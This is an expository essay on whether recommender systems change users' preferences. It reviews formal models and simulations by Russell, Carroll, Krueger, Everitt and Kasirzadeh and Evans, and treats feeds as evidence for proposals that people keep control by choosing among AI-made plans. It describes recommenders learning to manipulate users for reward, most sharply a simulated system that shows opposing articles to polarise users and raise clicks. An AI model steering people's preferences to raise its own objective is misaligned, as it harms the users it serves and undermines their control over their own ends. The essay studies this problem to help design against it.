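# Recommender systems as evidence on whether choosing among machine-offered options keeps people's ends their own

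## How recommenders work and why they bear on choosing among machine-made plans

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user to choose from. Recommenders fill social media feeds, the home pages of video and music services, and the rows of suggested products in online shops. Unlike search engines, they mostly work without a query, so users don't have to know what to ask for. Users are free to skip any post or video, but the operator sets the goal the system uses to select what they see, usually to raise clicks, viewing time or some other measure of use.

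The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the first widely known large-scale recommender to Amazon in the late 1990s. Social media companies made recommenders central to their products only in the 2010s. Billions of people now pick from machine-made lists, which makes recommenders a test case for the proposal that much more capable AI should draw up plans and people should keep control by choosing among them. The proposal works only if people's aims remain their own. If years of picking from a machine's lists can change what a person wants in a direction that suits the machine's goal, then picking is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

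### The recommendation loop

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderators and their software remove items that break the platform's rules, leaving a pool that can run to billions. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand *candidates*, and a slower model scores each one. Many systems then spread out topics and sources so that one prolific author does not fill the screen. The top items form the *slate*, the set the recommender shows at one moment.

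Most of the personalisation happens in the score. Its core is typically a weighted sum of predictions. For a user *u* and an item *i*,

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ · P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

Here *a* is a response that the platform can record, such as a click, a like or a reply. P(*a* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that user *u* will respond to item *i* in that way, and *w*ₐ is the weight the operator gives that response. In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post that fewer people like but more people feel they must answer, with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.42 and ranks higher.

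X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its feed in January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. In the notes to a May update, X (2026) lists fifteen responses that its model predicts, including replying, lingering on a post and blocking the author. Blocking and similar responses have negative weights, which push a post down. Other operators add other signals, such as the credibility of a source.

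The probabilities come from patterns in past behaviour. Narayanan reduces the task to asking how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity also depends largely on behaviour, since two people count as alike if they engaged with the same things, and two posts count as alike if the same people engaged with them. He calculates that spending an hour a day on TikTok for four years produces a record of more than half a million videos, if the videos average twenty seconds and the user skips half of them.

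The user then chooses, and the system adds the choice to its training data. Schnabel (2020) distinguishes implicit feedback, which a system collects passively from clicks, hovering and scrolling, from explicit feedback such as ratings, which people give on purpose. Ratings take effort, whereas clicks take no extra effort but leave people with little say over which of their actions count.

Each new version of the model is trained on people's reactions to slates that an earlier version picked, and people cannot click on something they were never shown. Narayanan also points out that if a user engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts, some of that reflects taste and some reflects the habit of looking at the top of a list, and engineers have to separate the two. Operators also show people unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it, which may give them new interests, so the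 slate that measures a user's tastes may also change them.

### Engagement, objectives and ends

A recommender's *objective* is the quantity its operator trains or tunes it to maximise. *Engagement* is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, used to measure success. As Stray and colleagues define it, operators choose these behaviours because they think the behaviours correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, though operators can be wrong about this.

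Narayanan explains that operators settle for engagement because they can measure it for every post. A company may care about revenue, about users who are happy and come back, and perhaps about civic goals. But these goals don't help much in deciding which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure how such a small decision affects the goals in the long run.

A person's *ends* are what they are ultimately trying to get or do, as opposed to the means of getting it. Someone may open an app to keep in touch with a sister abroad. Keeping in touch is the end, and the app and the photographs on it are means. Engagement data record only what people choose, so inferring their ends from the data requires an assumption.

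Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what observers infer from their behaviour. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford illustrates the usual argument for trusting behaviour with people who say they want independent bookshops in their town centre, but the bookshops go bust because everyone orders online. He finds some truth in this argument. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines revealed preferences more narrowly, as the choices people make within the options they notice. It contrasts them with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. The narrower definition matters a great deal for feeds because the recommender supplies most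 of the options there are to notice.

The standard justification for recommenders is still that a good one makes users better off by estimating what they prefer and giving them more of it. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes this as the dominant narrative in the literature and argues that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. The loop suggests one difficulty, which is that if a slate can change what a person prefers, "give people what they prefer" could refer to their preference before the slate or after it.

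### Drexler's proposal

A *planning assistant* is an AI system that proposes courses of action for a person to choose from. Its appeal is that the person can reject a bad proposal, whereas a powerful system that acts on its own may do great damage if someone has specified its goal slightly wrong.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treats advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks rather than the single agent with goals in the world that others had imagined. One of these services is planning, which relates means to ends that people supply. Drexler grants that the need for speed will push people to let machines decide in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He sees little pressure to give up control of strategic decisions, which leave more time and carry higher stakes, because a system that can make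 excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even a leader in a hurry could scan the options and choose by instinct. Drexler expects such a system to manipulate the person choosing if its designers optimise advice for the results it produces, since advice that nobody follows produces nothing. He would instead have them optimise the expected result *given that the client accepts the advice*. This measure does not depend on how likely acceptance is, so a slanted description of the options gains nothing. He does not trust competition to favour this design, because where developers compete for demand, he warns, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news that draws the most attention is often false.

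A recommender's score for an item depends largely on the probability that the user will take it, which Drexler would leave out. His argument about manipulation also concerns one choice at a time, with the client's ends already set. Feeds provide evidence on a separate question, whether people's ends stay the same over thousands of choices. A later section compares feeds with planning assistants in detail.

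### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders can change people's preferences. He considers an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. He argues that it does better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by showing users what they already like, because it can then present items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

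Russell explained the mechanism in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum. The algorithm has no information that human beings exist. It represents each person as a click history, such as the last thousand items shown and whether the person clicked each one. From these histories it learns a rule for picking the next item, and training favours the rule that brings the most clicks over the long run. The algorithm can therefore choose an item that gets no click today if it leads to more clicks later. Nobody at the company has to intend any of this, and Russell is willing to believe that nobody did.

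Platforms could in principle gain a lot from users being more predictable. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, because people are hard to predict. But a system that predicts single clicks so poorly may also be poor at predicting how a person will change.

The argument applies only to a *long-horizon* system, which maximises the total response over many slates. A *myopic* system maximises the response to the next slate only, so it ignores any change in the user that would increase responses later. The weighted sum above is myopic as it stands, and a later section examines doubts about whether Russell's claim describes systems now in use. He told the Forum that the available evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies hold the decisive records.

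Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, extends the worry to any machine that serves human preferences. Experience must change what people want, since nobody is born with an adult's preferences. A machine might therefore subtly influence a person's surroundings over time until their preferences become easier to satisfy. Russell notes that culture and propaganda already shape preferences in ways that serve existing power structures. Because preferences change, it is also unclear whether the machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035.

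### Four claims

Discussions of recommenders tend to confuse at least four claims. For example, someone may conclude from people's regret about an evening on an app that the app has changed what they want. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, so each later section states which of the four its evidence bears on.

The simplest is *misreading*, in which the user is unchanged but the system serves behaviour that the user does not endorse. A man means to be asleep by eleven, watches clips of street fights until one, and wishes he had not. His wish to sleep has not changed, but the system treats two hours of viewing as a record of his ends and lines up more fights for tomorrow. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give other cases, such as a reply written in anger or a click made only to find out more. Ashton and Franklin (2022) would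 call the fights a guilty pleasure, something the man likes while wishing that he did not. They call such preferences about preferences *meta-preferences*.

Under *changed circumstances*, only the user's information, habits or followed accounts change, not their ends. Suppose a woman who has long wanted company on her runs sees a post about a running club two streets away. She joins and follows a dozen of the members, and her feed fills with posts about races. Her behaviour has changed, but she still wants company on her runs and has found a better way to get it. A false post about the club's fees could have kept her away, also without changing her ends.

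*Changed preferences* means that the user comes to want different things. A teenager who knew chess and found it dull gets a run of chess clips, warms to the game, and a year later gives up football practice for it. His case differs from the runner's because, with information and options held fixed, he now ranks the same options differently. Such a shift need not be a harm, since a recommender can cause one that the user welcomes, as Ashton and Franklin point out. They add that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because that requires knowing the user's meta-preferences.

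The last is Russell's, *change because it pays*, in which the system causes the shift because the shift raises its objective. Suppose a keen gardener is now most likely to click on videos about roses. In the click histories of millions of other people, two weeks of videos about celebrity feuds tend to come before months of heavy clicking. A long-horizon system may then fill her recommendations with feuds, even though she skips most of them and clicks less this month, because she will click more in total once she becomes interested in them.

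A shift in a user's preferences can raise the system's objective without having happened for that reason. The chess clips may simply have been the most likely to win the teenager's next click, and the hours he later spent on chess videos an incidental gain for the platform. The test is whether the system would have served the same items if his new taste had brought no extra clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes this distinction precise with two causal links. A system has an incentive to control a user's opinion only if content influences the opinion and the updated opinion influences the objective. Preferences can change through the first link alone. Designers can do little about that link, but they can cut the second, for instance by rewarding predicted clicks, provided that the prediction leaves out any effect of the changed opinion. Even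 when both links are in place, training still has to find a sequence of slates that exploits the incentive.

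## Models of when it pays a recommender to change its users

Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on how people choose, how exposure changes them, and how far ahead the system counts its gains. Formal models fix all three by assumption, which makes it possible to calculate when changing users would benefit the recommender.

### A model of choice

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues set out a basic model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A list of numbers, *x*, describes an item, with one number for each feature, such as how much of a video is cooking and how much is politics. A second list, *u*, describes the user's preferences by how much the user likes each feature. The item's value to the user is *u·x*, the sum of each feature multiplied by the user's liking for it. A user with *u* = (0.8, 0.2) values a pure cooking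 video, *x* = (1, 0), at 0.8 and a pure politics video, *x* = (0, 1), at 0.2.

People do not always pick what they like best, so choice in the model is a matter of probability. Faced with a slate *s*, the user picks item *x* with probability

P(*x* | *s*, *u*) ∝ P(*s* = *x*) · exp(β *u·x*)

P(*s* = *x*) is the item's share of the slate, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total for the whole slate makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and at a very high β the user nearly always picks the best item. Economists call this rule a conditional logit model. If the slate holds one cooking video and one politics video, the user above picks cooking 65% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 4.

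A user with the higher β is easier to predict and also worth more to the platform. The average value of what they pick is 0.75, compared with 0.59 at the lower β, with the same preferences and slate. This is an exact version of Russell's claim about predictable users. Carroll and colleagues give two more reasons why some preferences are worth more to a platform than others. The catalogue may hold more content that suits those preferences, and strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones.

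The model then runs in rounds. In each round, the recommender chooses a slate using its *policy*, a rule that selects the next slate based on past slates and picks. The user picks an item, and *u* may change as a result. The recommender observes the picks but never *u* itself.

Carroll and colleagues concede that *u* stands for whatever drives behaviour at the moment and does not capture long-term preferences. A woman who hears of a running club and a woman who comes to love running might both start clicking on races, and *u* would change in the same way for both. A shift in *u* could therefore come from changed circumstances or changed preferences.

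### A detour that pays

Suppose each slate holds one video, which the user clicks or ignores. The user clicks on video A with probability 0.4 and on video B with probability 0.1. A might be commentary from the user's own political side, and B commentary from the other side, which makes them keener on their own. Showing B twice permanently raises the probability of a click on A to 0.7.

Over ten rounds, always showing A yields 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 expected clicks. Showing B twice and then A eight times yields 2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.7 = 5.8. Showing B first loses 0.6 expected clicks over the first two rounds and gains 0.3 in every round after that, so the two strategies tie at four rounds, and showing B first yields more clicks over five or more.

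| Rounds | Always A | B twice, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The choice rule applies here if ignoring the video counts as an option with value 0. With β at 1, a click probability of 0.4 then corresponds to a value *u·x* of −0.41, and 0.7 to a value of 0.85. Because the video is the same, the change in value comes from a change in *u*.

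A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows A in every round. A long-horizon system that adds up clicks over five rounds or more takes the detour. Many long-horizon systems have no fixed end date and instead use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a click's value by γ for each round of delay. The detour then gives a higher discounted total if 0.1 + 0.6γ² is greater than 0.4, which requires γ above about 0.71. A system with γ = 0.5 looks ahead, but it discounts future clicks too heavily to give up clicks now for a keener user later.

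### Learning the users or changing them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose operators judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its outputs. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data will meet snowy roads in winter, but it did not cause that shift in its inputs. The term covers good shifts as well as bad ones, since a system that warns drivers of a coming collision causes a shift when they brake, as it is meant to.

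A recommender can shift its inputs by changing a user's interests or by changing who uses the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Its recommender then becomes more accurate even though nobody's views have changed.

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which planning ahead more than doubles the number of recommendations users like, solely by affecting which users leave and when. Half of the users like items in one category with probability 0.95, and the other half with probability 0.1. A second category suits both groups about equally, at 0.79 and 0.81. Users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. A myopic policy always shows the second category, which has the better average, and gets 4.01 liked recommendations per user. The best policy always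 shows the first category and gets 9.55, because it keeps half of the users for a long time and loses most of the others at once. The paper also proves that the gap between the two policies can be arbitrarily large. Users' tastes are fixed throughout, so a long-horizon system's lead in clicks is not in itself evidence that it has changed what anyone wants.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three senses in which a system can have an incentive for a behaviour. The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. In the example above, an incentive to show B is present whenever the score covers five or more rounds. It is hidden from a system that learns only from the next click.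 A long-horizon system might still fail to pursue it, for example because it has too little data to connect two ignored showings of B with later clicks on A.

Engineers can therefore make a system safer by hiding an incentive from it, but a change elsewhere in the training may reveal that incentive again. Suppose an engineer runs twenty myopic recommenders side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. One of them shows B twice by mistake. Ten rounds later, its users are clicking more than the other recommenders' users, so the engineer copies it, along with the mistake. Each recommender was optimizing only for the next click, but the engineer was selecting for clicks over many rounds. Krueger and colleagues found this effect in experiments with this kind of selection.

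They add that removing a system's incentive to change people differs from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument, and a system that worked to prevent this would also do harm.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for analysing causal links like the two in the previous section, from content to opinion and from opinion to objective. The method uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what and never form a loop. A square marks the system's decision, a diamond marks the quantity it maximises, and circles mark everything else. An arrow into the square marks information the system has when it decides.

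In their diagram of a recommender, the user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which informs the choice of posts. The posts affect clicks directly. They also affect clicks along a second path:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X exists when the system's score depends on what its decision does to X, leaving aside everything else that the decision does. Write U for the score and X*d* for the value that X would take under some decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the system knows,

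E[U with X set to X*d*] ≠ E[U]

for some *d*. In the click example, let the decision be the whole sequence of ten videos and let X be the user's taste. The best sequence earns 5.8 clicks. Now imagine showing that same sequence to a user whose taste had developed as if they had seen only A. Their probability of clicking on A would still be 0.4, and the sequence would earn 0.2 + 8 × 0.4 = 3.4. The two totals differ, so the incentive exists, and 2.4 of the 5.8 clicks come by way of the changed taste.

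Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. The user's original opinions fail this test because, although they affect clicks, no arrow runs from the posts to them. A variable with no path to the score also fails, even if every optimal policy disturbs it, and any change in it is a side effect.

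A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. In the click example, the best sequence over three rounds is to show A every time, which earns 1.2 clicks. That sequence would earn 1.5 if the user's taste had developed as if they had seen B twice, so by the definition the system still has an incentive to control taste. No optimal system acts on it, because showing B loses more clicks than the keener user adds.

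The repair described earlier, rewarding predicted clicks, removes the path through influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predicting model on how each post would do if the platform offered it alone. In the click example, the detour then scores 3.4 and always showing A scores 4.0, so the system shows A.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to recommenders trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and reward. In their model, the state is a record of how recent recommendations did, an action is the next recommendation, and the reward is a number the system calculates from the record. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state.

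Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the record leaves out something essential, the user's interests. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θ for the user's interests. Earlier recommendations can affect θ, and θ affects the next state, so a recommendation can affect reward by changing the user's interests and, through them, later clicks.

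They give two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a system if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some point, meaning that it can influence the user's interests and that doing so in a particular way would raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something other than what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

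A system can exploit user tampering only if tampering is learnable, but even then it may never learn to do it. In the click example, if recommendations had no influence on the user, A would stay at 0.4 and a system trained under those conditions would open with A. A system that opens with B is therefore exploiting user tampering.

This comparison is close to the earlier test for change because it pays, which checks whether a system would have served the same items if the new taste had brought no extra clicks. Taken literally, though, it also flags some innocent cases. The teenager from the earlier example warmed to chess after a run of chess clips, and a myopic system now shows him chess because he is likely to click on it. In a world without influence, he would still prefer football after the same clips, and the same training would have taught the system to show him football. The recommendations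 differ, even though the system only followed a change that had already happened. The comparison isolates such change only when applied to the recommendations that came before the new taste.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Their θ, like *u*, thus covers both changed circumstances and changed preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish user tampering from *reward-function tampering*, in which a system interferes with how its results are scored. Reward-function tampering assumes an intended standard, such as what the system's owner really wants, that does not depend on anything the system does. The system is rewarded according to its estimate of that standard, so it can gain by pushing the estimate towards something easy to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat a recommender's user as part of the environment rather than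 as the standard, even though the user's response decides the reward. The recommender's reward function is an explicit rule, such as one point per click, and it stays as the designers wrote it. The user's interests help to determine which state follows a recommendation, so influencing those interests is tampering with the environment's transitions.

The classification matters because several known remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the true hidden standard has no effect on the next state the system observes, a condition recommenders cannot meet. A recommender's next state records whether the user clicked, which depends directly on the user's interests. If designers removed clicks from the state, the system could not learn which recommendations succeed.

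One remedy that might carry over is to reward the engagement predicted by a model of the user's initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this fails to account for people who change of their own accord. Someone who becomes interested in politics after moving to a new city would still see little political content, because the model would be based on their old preferences. If designers instead update the model from the user's behaviour, it will also include changes caused by the system's own recommendations. A solution would have to separate these two sources of change, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an open problem.

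### Drift without an incentive

Preferences can also drift when no system benefits from it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) tracks a user's interest in each item, written μ. In its simplest simulated case, a click raises μ a little and ignoring the item lowers it. The paper calls interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if the interests may come back in between, and strong if they move away for good.

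To study the user alone, they first suppose that the system shows the same item forever. The user's interest still degenerates weakly if each showing has some chance of raising it when it is above a certain level and some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. It degenerates strongly if, in addition, the size of each change is limited and interest that is already extreme moves further outward, on average, by more than some fixed amount per showing.

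A simpler version without chance shows what the result depends on:

μ(*t*+1) = (1 + *k*) · μ(*t*) + *b*

If *k* is positive, exposure increases liking and interest grows without limit. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. With *b* = 0 and a starting interest of 0.5, interest after twenty showings is 3.4 if *k* is 0.1 and 0.06 if *k* is −0.1. The model has to take as given whether people come to like what they see often or tire of it, because that is an empirical matter and probably differs between chess and a pop song.

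Where interests do reinforce themselves, the recommender mainly affects how fast they become extreme. A system that has an exact measure of the user's interests and always shows the strongest ones does no planning, but it keeps reinforcing interests that are already growing. Even random recommendations push such interests to extremes, though slowly. Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often it shows each item. In a catalogue of fixed size, at least one item must keep recurring indefinitely. A little randomness can also speed up the drift, because it helps the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. A system designed to pick those items would get the most clicks in the long run and would also move the user furthest, so an incentive to maximize clicks can speed up a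 drift that would have happened without it.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a still simpler case. A user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation *r* pulls it some of the way:

*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − α) · *x*(*t*) + α · *r*(*t*)

The strength of the pull is α, a number between 0 and 1. The feed responds only to each user's current opinion, showing content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds.

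This result depends on the feed offering only two positions. If it showed each user content exactly at their own opinion, so that *r* = *x*, the formula would leave everyone's opinion unchanged. Rounding to the nearest extreme polarises these users, and a feed designed to maximise engagement would round only if stronger content gets more engagement than closer content. De Pasquale and colleagues assume something like this when they take engagement to be proportional to *x* × *r*. (This measure suits a scale from −1 to 1 better than theirs, on which it favours content at 1 for everybody.) They note that in reality people also engage with material that offends or enrages them. In their model, mixing in random content keeps opinions away from the extremes but reduces engagement somewhat.

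Because drift needs no incentive, some researchers would limit the drift itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing the preferences that a policy is expected to produce with those under a baseline policy, and capping both the total difference and the size of any single step. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest using either the user's initial preferences or the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations. The first, which they call very crude, treats every change as suspect. The second allows for natural change, but random recommendations are not neutral if they also push interests outward, as they do in the model of Jiang and colleagues.

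### How heavily to weight engagement

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, consider a recommender that plans over an unlimited future and weighs engagement against several penalties. Their model covers many users, who influence one another on many topics. The logic is easier to see for one user and one topic, on a scale where 0 is neutral and where the opinion would settle at 0 without the recommender. The system then minimises, over time, a cost of

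−*e*·*x*·*r* + *p*·*x*² + *c*·*r*²

Here *e* is the weight on engagement, *p* is the combined weight on polarisation and on departures from the opinion's natural resting point, and *c* is the weight on strong or frequent recommendations. For a given opinion *x*, the recommendation that minimises the formula is *r* = *e*·*x*/(2*c*), which gives a minimum of (*p* − *e*²/4*c*) · *x*². If *p* is larger than *e*²/4*c*, the system does worse as the user's opinion becomes more extreme. If *p* is smaller, the minimum is negative and the system does better as the opinion becomes more extreme. With *p* = 2 and *c* = 1, the system does worse with extreme users when *e* is 2 and better when *e* is 4. Because *e* is squared, doubling it quadruples the value that *p* must exceed to keep the system from benefiting from extreme opinions.

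Mariano and Frasca prove a general version of this condition. When it holds, the best policy brings opinions to a stable resting point. Otherwise, the best policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no best policy. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes five forms the failure can take and treats the condition as a safeguard for designers.

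In this model, the recommender changes users because doing so serves its objective, which gives designers a specific place to intervene. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that the model assumes a recommender that observes every user's opinions, knows how users influence one another and can make its recommendations as strong as it likes. No real feed has that knowledge or freedom, so the unlimited growth is best taken as showing the direction in which a badly weighted objective pushes.

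### Users who push back

Most of these models treat the user as passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares people who always click with people who click less in order to protect their opinions. Those who always click drift far from their initial opinion, while those who adapt can keep the drift below a limit they choose and still keep using the platform. People who care much more about the content than about the drift do at least as well by always clicking. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends, and finds conditions under which recommendations stop directly affecting an adapting user's opinion in the long run. This defence works only for people who remember what they used to think and notice that they are moving away from it. It would do little for the teenager with the chess clips, who saw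 no reason to resist.

People may also resist without meaning to. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing views, by making a recommendation's influence depend on the user's prior beliefs through a bell-shaped curve. Sending everyone the same recommendation can then lead to either of two stable outcomes, so a campaign to move a whole population one way may have unintended consequences.

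Other models treat what looks like a new taste as a discovery. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a provider decides what to offer a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and learns about them from what she consumes. Varied experience helps her learn what she likes. If the provider keeps offering similar things, she learns little from each one, and a mistaken belief about her own taste can persist or grow. Her clicks would change much as they would if her tastes had changed, although only her beliefs about her tastes have. The provider can still do her a disservice by keeping her from finding out what she likes.

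### Existence and size

The models show that a recommender can have an incentive to change its users without anyone intending it. Given a rule for how people choose, a rule for how exposure changes them and a long enough time horizon, some systems provably score higher by changing their users. The models cannot show how large the gain is in practice, because it depends on quantities whose values are assumed in the models.

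Small changes to the click example can reverse its result. If two showings of B raise A's probability only to 0.45, the detour's total clicks overtake those from always showing A in the fifteenth round instead of the fifth. If A still rises to 0.7 but each showing of B carries a one-in-five chance that the user leaves for good, the detour earns 3.8 clicks over ten rounds, fewer than always showing A. In all these versions, the posts shown affect later clicks by changing the user's taste.

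Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and they warn that not all real settings will have that property. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Measuring it would take data on how seeing one item changes people's response to another, perhaps weeks later. A recommender would have to detect the same effect in its own noisy records before it could exploit it.

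## What recommenders learn to do with simulated users

Researchers have used simulated users to test whether recommenders learn to change their users when doing so is rewarded. Each simulated user is a small program with known preferences, a rule for choosing and a rule for how exposure changes those preferences. Researchers can therefore compare what each user wanted before and after exposure, which nobody can do directly with people.

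The three studies that founded this line of work show whether ordinary training methods find and use a way of changing users when nobody has pointed it out. The researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the results are not evidence of whether, or how much, real people change in the same ways.

### Short-sighted systems that invest

Krueger and colleagues began with two tests simple enough that a system would almost certainly use any incentive its training revealed. In one, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A system that always defects earns −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained systems to maximise only the current round's reward, so a system passes the test if it defects. In the other test, a system predicts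 two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for both is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one removes all variation from the other in the next round.

The systems passed with ordinary training. The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which they regularly replaced the worst 20% of a population of systems with copies of the strongest. Each system still learned only from its current reward, and the measure of success stayed the same, but many systems now failed both tests. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement.

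Systems failed even when replacement came after every round, which leaves no time for an investment to mature. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, because a system that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and is collecting the benefit of that earlier move. They found the same confusion without a population. *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs although they had set it to ignore future rewards. This result required a particular starting state and memory, but it means that operators cannot make a system myopic just by setting its discount factor to zero.

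The researchers then built a crude news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top for a user, that user's type becomes more interested in that type of article. Users who like what they get come back more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. In 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten rounds.

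Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests move faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Some of this would happen with any accurate recommender, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy, and found that selection caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. If so, finding that a weak recommender doesn't change its users is little evidence that a stronger one trained in the same way won't.

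### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose simulation dates from 2021, studied a recommender that plans ahead by design. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There are five users, and each has a starting probability of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
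| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under the simulation's built-in rule, an article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side. It multiplies that probability by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies in which a lot of content from the other side hardened people's views. The centrist user's preferences stay the same whatever articles are shown.

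The recommender gets one point per click. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked, so it has no information about the rule. The researchers trained it with Q-learning, this time with a discount factor of 0.999, so that later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it shows mainly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks reveal the kind of user. In the second quarter it shows mainly right-wing articles, which the user mostly ignores. In the second half it shows mainly left-wing articles, which the user now clicks more often than at the start. With right-wing users, the pattern is the same with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with four users it had not trained on.

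A rough calculation shows why the second phase increases total clicks. A strong left-wing user who sees only left-wing articles makes 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article raises the probability of a click on a left-wing one by 9.4%, seven of them raise it from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. The whole session then yields about 18 clicks, even though the seven right-wing articles get less than one click in total.

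The centrist user got recommendations in line with their starting preferences. This counts against the more innocent explanation that the recommender shows opposing articles only to explore or add variety, because it gave up clicks to show unpopular articles only where doing so would change the user. The policy is therefore a clear case of a recommender changing users because that increases its reward.

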